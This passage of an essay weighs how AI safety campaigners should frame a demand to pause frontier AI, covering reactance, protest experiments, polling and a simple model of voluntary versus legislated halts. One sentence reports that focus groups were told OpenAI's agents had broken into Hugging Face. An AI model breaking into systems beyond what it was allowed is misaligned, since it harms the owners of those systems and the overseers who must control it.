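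One reader drew a more useful distinction between criticizing what people do and making claims about what they are. If campaigners call Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, a murderer, she may decide she has nothing to lose by ignoring them. Other people may also stop trying to talk to her. The essay and its replies contain no data on this, but the experiment in which a personal insult caused a boomerang effect makes it more plausible.

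Violence is also a risk. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, condemned the attack and all violence. We can't tell from one attack whether a softer demand would make violence less likely, but the attack may have made builders warier of the whole movement.

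### The case for a demand builders dislike

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued the opposite in 2023. She wanted a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models until it was safe to proceed.

Her main audience was voters. She argued that public pressure would give politicians more power against the industry's lobbyists and let safety advocates make fewer compromises. It could also make companies more willing to accept voluntary rules to improve their image. Without that pressure, she thought, companies had little reason except kindness to do what safety advocates asked. People who relied on the companies for a salary or access to models might also come to share the companies' view of the problem.

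If Elmore is right, Ruth's comfort is a poor measure of a campaign's success. Ruth might feel comfortable with a request because it would change nothing.

Elmore also thought a pause was a good opening demand. "Pause AI" is easy to understand, whereas "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A demand for a halt might make licensing or compulsory testing look moderate, and it would require companies to prove their systems safe rather than critics to prove them dangerous. Campaigners who opened with licensing might have to settle for less. Dan Hendrycks's experience gives this some support, since he moved to a blunter demand after companies had, by his account, blocked narrow rules for years.

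She wanted groups to take different approaches. In the animal welfare movement, she noted, the Humane League campaigned against the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute celebrated Tyson's investment in a company developing alternatives to conventional meat. Some AI safety groups could similarly work with builders while others pressured them.

Her historical evidence is weaker. She cited the abolition of slavery, votes for women and Prohibition in the United States, all of which campaigners achieved. To estimate how often firm demands succeed, we would also need to count the movements that made them and failed. Prohibition is also an awkward model, because it lasted only 13 years.

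Elmore recognised that public campaigns could turn AI into a party-political issue. She imagined Donald Trump calling for a pause and his opponents rejecting the idea as a result. She thought campaigners couldn't do much about this risk except build a broad coalition, and that AI would become political whether or not they got involved.

### Pleasing voters can also dilute a demand

By 2026, some AI safety advocates had begun using social media to try to reach the public. In the previous decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors had instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped create a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government.

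Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants a broad movement that includes people worried about jobs, surveillance and data centres. He told Transformer that concerns about AI safety would be left out of legislation if their supporters stayed out of politics. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, also favours starting with other concerns, which he calls "side roads".

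The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would end up abandoning the issue of existential risk. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

Leicht has identified a problem that Elmore would need to answer. A campaigner who stops worrying about Ruth's approval still needs someone else's. If voters care mainly about data centres, a campaign that follows their priorities could win bans on new ones in some towns without affecting frontier training.

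Ngo himself was also less keen on private persuasion than his two scenarios might suggest. In a survey of AI safety experts about two years before Transformer's article, he criticised the field for relying too much on fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image.

### What protest experiments add

Aggressive campaigns involve tactics as well as demands, and experiments on protest have tested how tactics affect support. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on several movements, including animal-rights and anti-abortion campaigns. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested more moderately. In five of the six experiments, people also supported the cause itself less. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to people identifying less with the protesters.

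However, an unpopular group can help its more moderate allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this "radical flank" effect in two online experiments, on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. When one group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants thought a moderate group in the same movement was less radical and supported it more.

Radical tactics caused this effect, but a radical agenda did not. This makes it less likely that demanding a pause will make other proposals look moderate, as Elmore hopes, because PauseAI combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics. But participants in these experiments responded to short descriptions of groups, while Elmore was predicting how political debate would change over years.

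Stop AI may be closer to a radical flank, since UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. If the result carries over, Stop AI could make PauseAI look more reasonable to the public. But builders might not distinguish between the two groups if they think both want to end their work.

Studies of real protests have had less consistent results. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a self-published randomised trial in the United Kingdom, compared 2,573 people who had read a news article about a disruptive environmental protest with 649 who had not. Reading an article made people think more about the environment. The trial used 100 real articles, which makes it more realistic than one with invented protests, but it measured only how people responded to reading a single article.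 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, found that disruptive animal-rights protests can reduce support at first, but it reports in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* that the backlash in its later research did not last.

All of these studies are about the public. They don't show how protests affect the people whose work the protesters want to stop, which is what Ngo was worried about.

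### What voters want

Most Americans support a temporary pause when pollsters ask about it on its own. In a 2025 survey reported in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favoured pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey itself and had no obvious stake in the answer.

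The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more informative because it offered people alternatives. The institute publishes polls to inform policymakers and presents these results as support for binding oversight. In Britain, researchers at King's College London asked about regulation rather than a pause. Their *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) gives the survey dates, and ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports the relevant result.

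| Survey | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 American adults | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely American voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same survey | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
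| Same survey | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they can control it | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| King's College London, April 2026, British public | Close regulation of AI companies, even if it slows development | About two-thirds in favour |

Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Trying to win over voters is therefore not a good reason by itself to demand a halt. A campaigner who cared only about majority opinion might ask for standards, which many builders would also find easier to accept.

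The details of the question probably favoured the standards. The institute described specific safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control, so voters may have thought standards would remove the danger without a ban. If campaigners convinced them that no standard could do this yet, more might choose the ban.

The 82% result also suggests that campaigners could demand a rule against building AI smarter than humans until companies show they could control it. If companies can't show this, the rule would amount to a ban, but it would also give builders a way to end the restriction by solving the problem. However, people tend to agree with survey statements, especially when the survey mentions no drawbacks, so support would probably be lower in a real political fight.

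Supporting a policy is also different from being willing to campaign for it. The London march that PauseAI helped to organise in February 2026 drew about 300 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, which calls it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI risks.

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to test which AI harms would move people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an online essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of mobilisation, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of readers moved, and the essay does not give the size of the effects. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

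The low score for extinction is similar to the result Trippenbach and colleagues got in the United States. But the British trial, as the essay describes it, compared different dangers and did not test a pause or any protest tactic, so it can't show whether "stop" persuades more people than "slow down".

Researchers can also get different rankings by asking about threat instead of action. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Social Change Lab has a practical interest in this work. Its funding bid for such message tests, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and advice to at least two advocacy groups. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the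 trial.

### Do campaigners need builders' endorsement?

Builders could help campaigners persuade the public, since a warning from someone who makes the technology might sound especially credible. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, casts some doubt on this. Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans in July and August. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

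In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

The comparison isn't controlled, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber and added an acknowledgement that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Engagious also doesn't name its client, and it describes one script as "pro-safety" and the opposing script as full of weak arguments, which is reason to be cautious about its enthusiasm.

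However, the result suggests that campaigners can persuade some voters with a real incident when statements from company heads don't work. Campaigners would still benefit from good relations with builders, who are often the first to know that something has gone wrong.

Participants in the first round also supported specific safety rules, such as government tests and a way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince voters that AI could kill everyone to win their support for these rules. Engagious did not test support for a pause. People might need to be more worried to support one, because it would require more sacrifice.

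### When is it worth hardening builders to win the public?

Suppose a campaigner writes, "Reckless companies are gambling with your children's lives. Make them stop." Most voters have never trained a large AI model and don't expect to, so the demand threatens no freedom they care about. It may even offer them more control over their lives. But Ruth would lose a freedom and feel accused of recklessness. Reactance theory therefore predicts that the same message could win over the public while making builders more hostile.

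No study seems to have tested one message on both groups, but a simple calculation shows when the trade would be worth making. Let *v* be the chance that companies agree to a halt themselves, and *l* the chance that governments impose one if they don't. The overall chance of a halt is

*v* + (1 − *v*) × *l*

Two campaigners might agree that an aggressive campaign would halve the chance of a voluntary halt, because it annoys builders, and double the chance of a law, because it rouses voters. They might disagree only about how likely companies are to stop voluntarily.

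| | Mild campaign | Aggressive campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First campaigner, who has some faith in the companies | *v* = 20%, *l* = 5%; overall 24% | *v* = 10%, *l* = 10%; overall 19% |
| Second campaigner, who has almost none | *v* = 2%, *l* = 5%; overall 7% | *v* = 1%, *l* = 10%; overall 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that two people can agree completely about how builders and voters would react and still choose opposite campaigns. To settle their disagreement, they would need evidence about whether companies would ever stop without a law, rather than better evidence about reactance.

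Builders can also affect the chance of a law passing. If the aggressive campaign made them lobby so hard that this chance stayed at 5%, the second campaigner's overall chance would be only 6%, slightly worse than with the mild campaign. The link between reactance and activism found in the vaccination experiment would then matter more than any loss of private goodwill.

An aggressive campaign makes sense on Ngo's assumptions if the public won't demand regulation without one. In his first scenario, Ngo assumes the public will demand regulation and considers only whether enough competent people will be ready when that happens. If voters stay quiet, those people may have no new institutions to join.

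On Elmore's assumptions, softening the demand makes sense if a law would depend on builders' cooperation. She thought governments could enforce a pause by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which came largely from Nvidia. If that works, governments need little help from builders. But if developers can make models much more capable without more chips, inspectors may need engineers to report what their companies are doing.

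Campaigners who ask for less than a halt also have to judge how much the smaller request is worth. If they have a 40% chance of getting verification tools and a 10% chance of getting a halt, the tools are the better request only if they are worth more than a quarter as much as a halt. Campaigners could easily think so if they see the tools as a step towards a halt, but not if they expect governments to build the tools and never use them.

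Calling AI engineers murderers doesn't help campaigners, whether they are trying to win over engineers or voters. Voters can be angry that a few executives make decisions for everyone without believing that about the engineers who work for them. Campaigners can therefore demand a binding halt and criticise the companies' power while still leaving engineers a respectable way to change sides.
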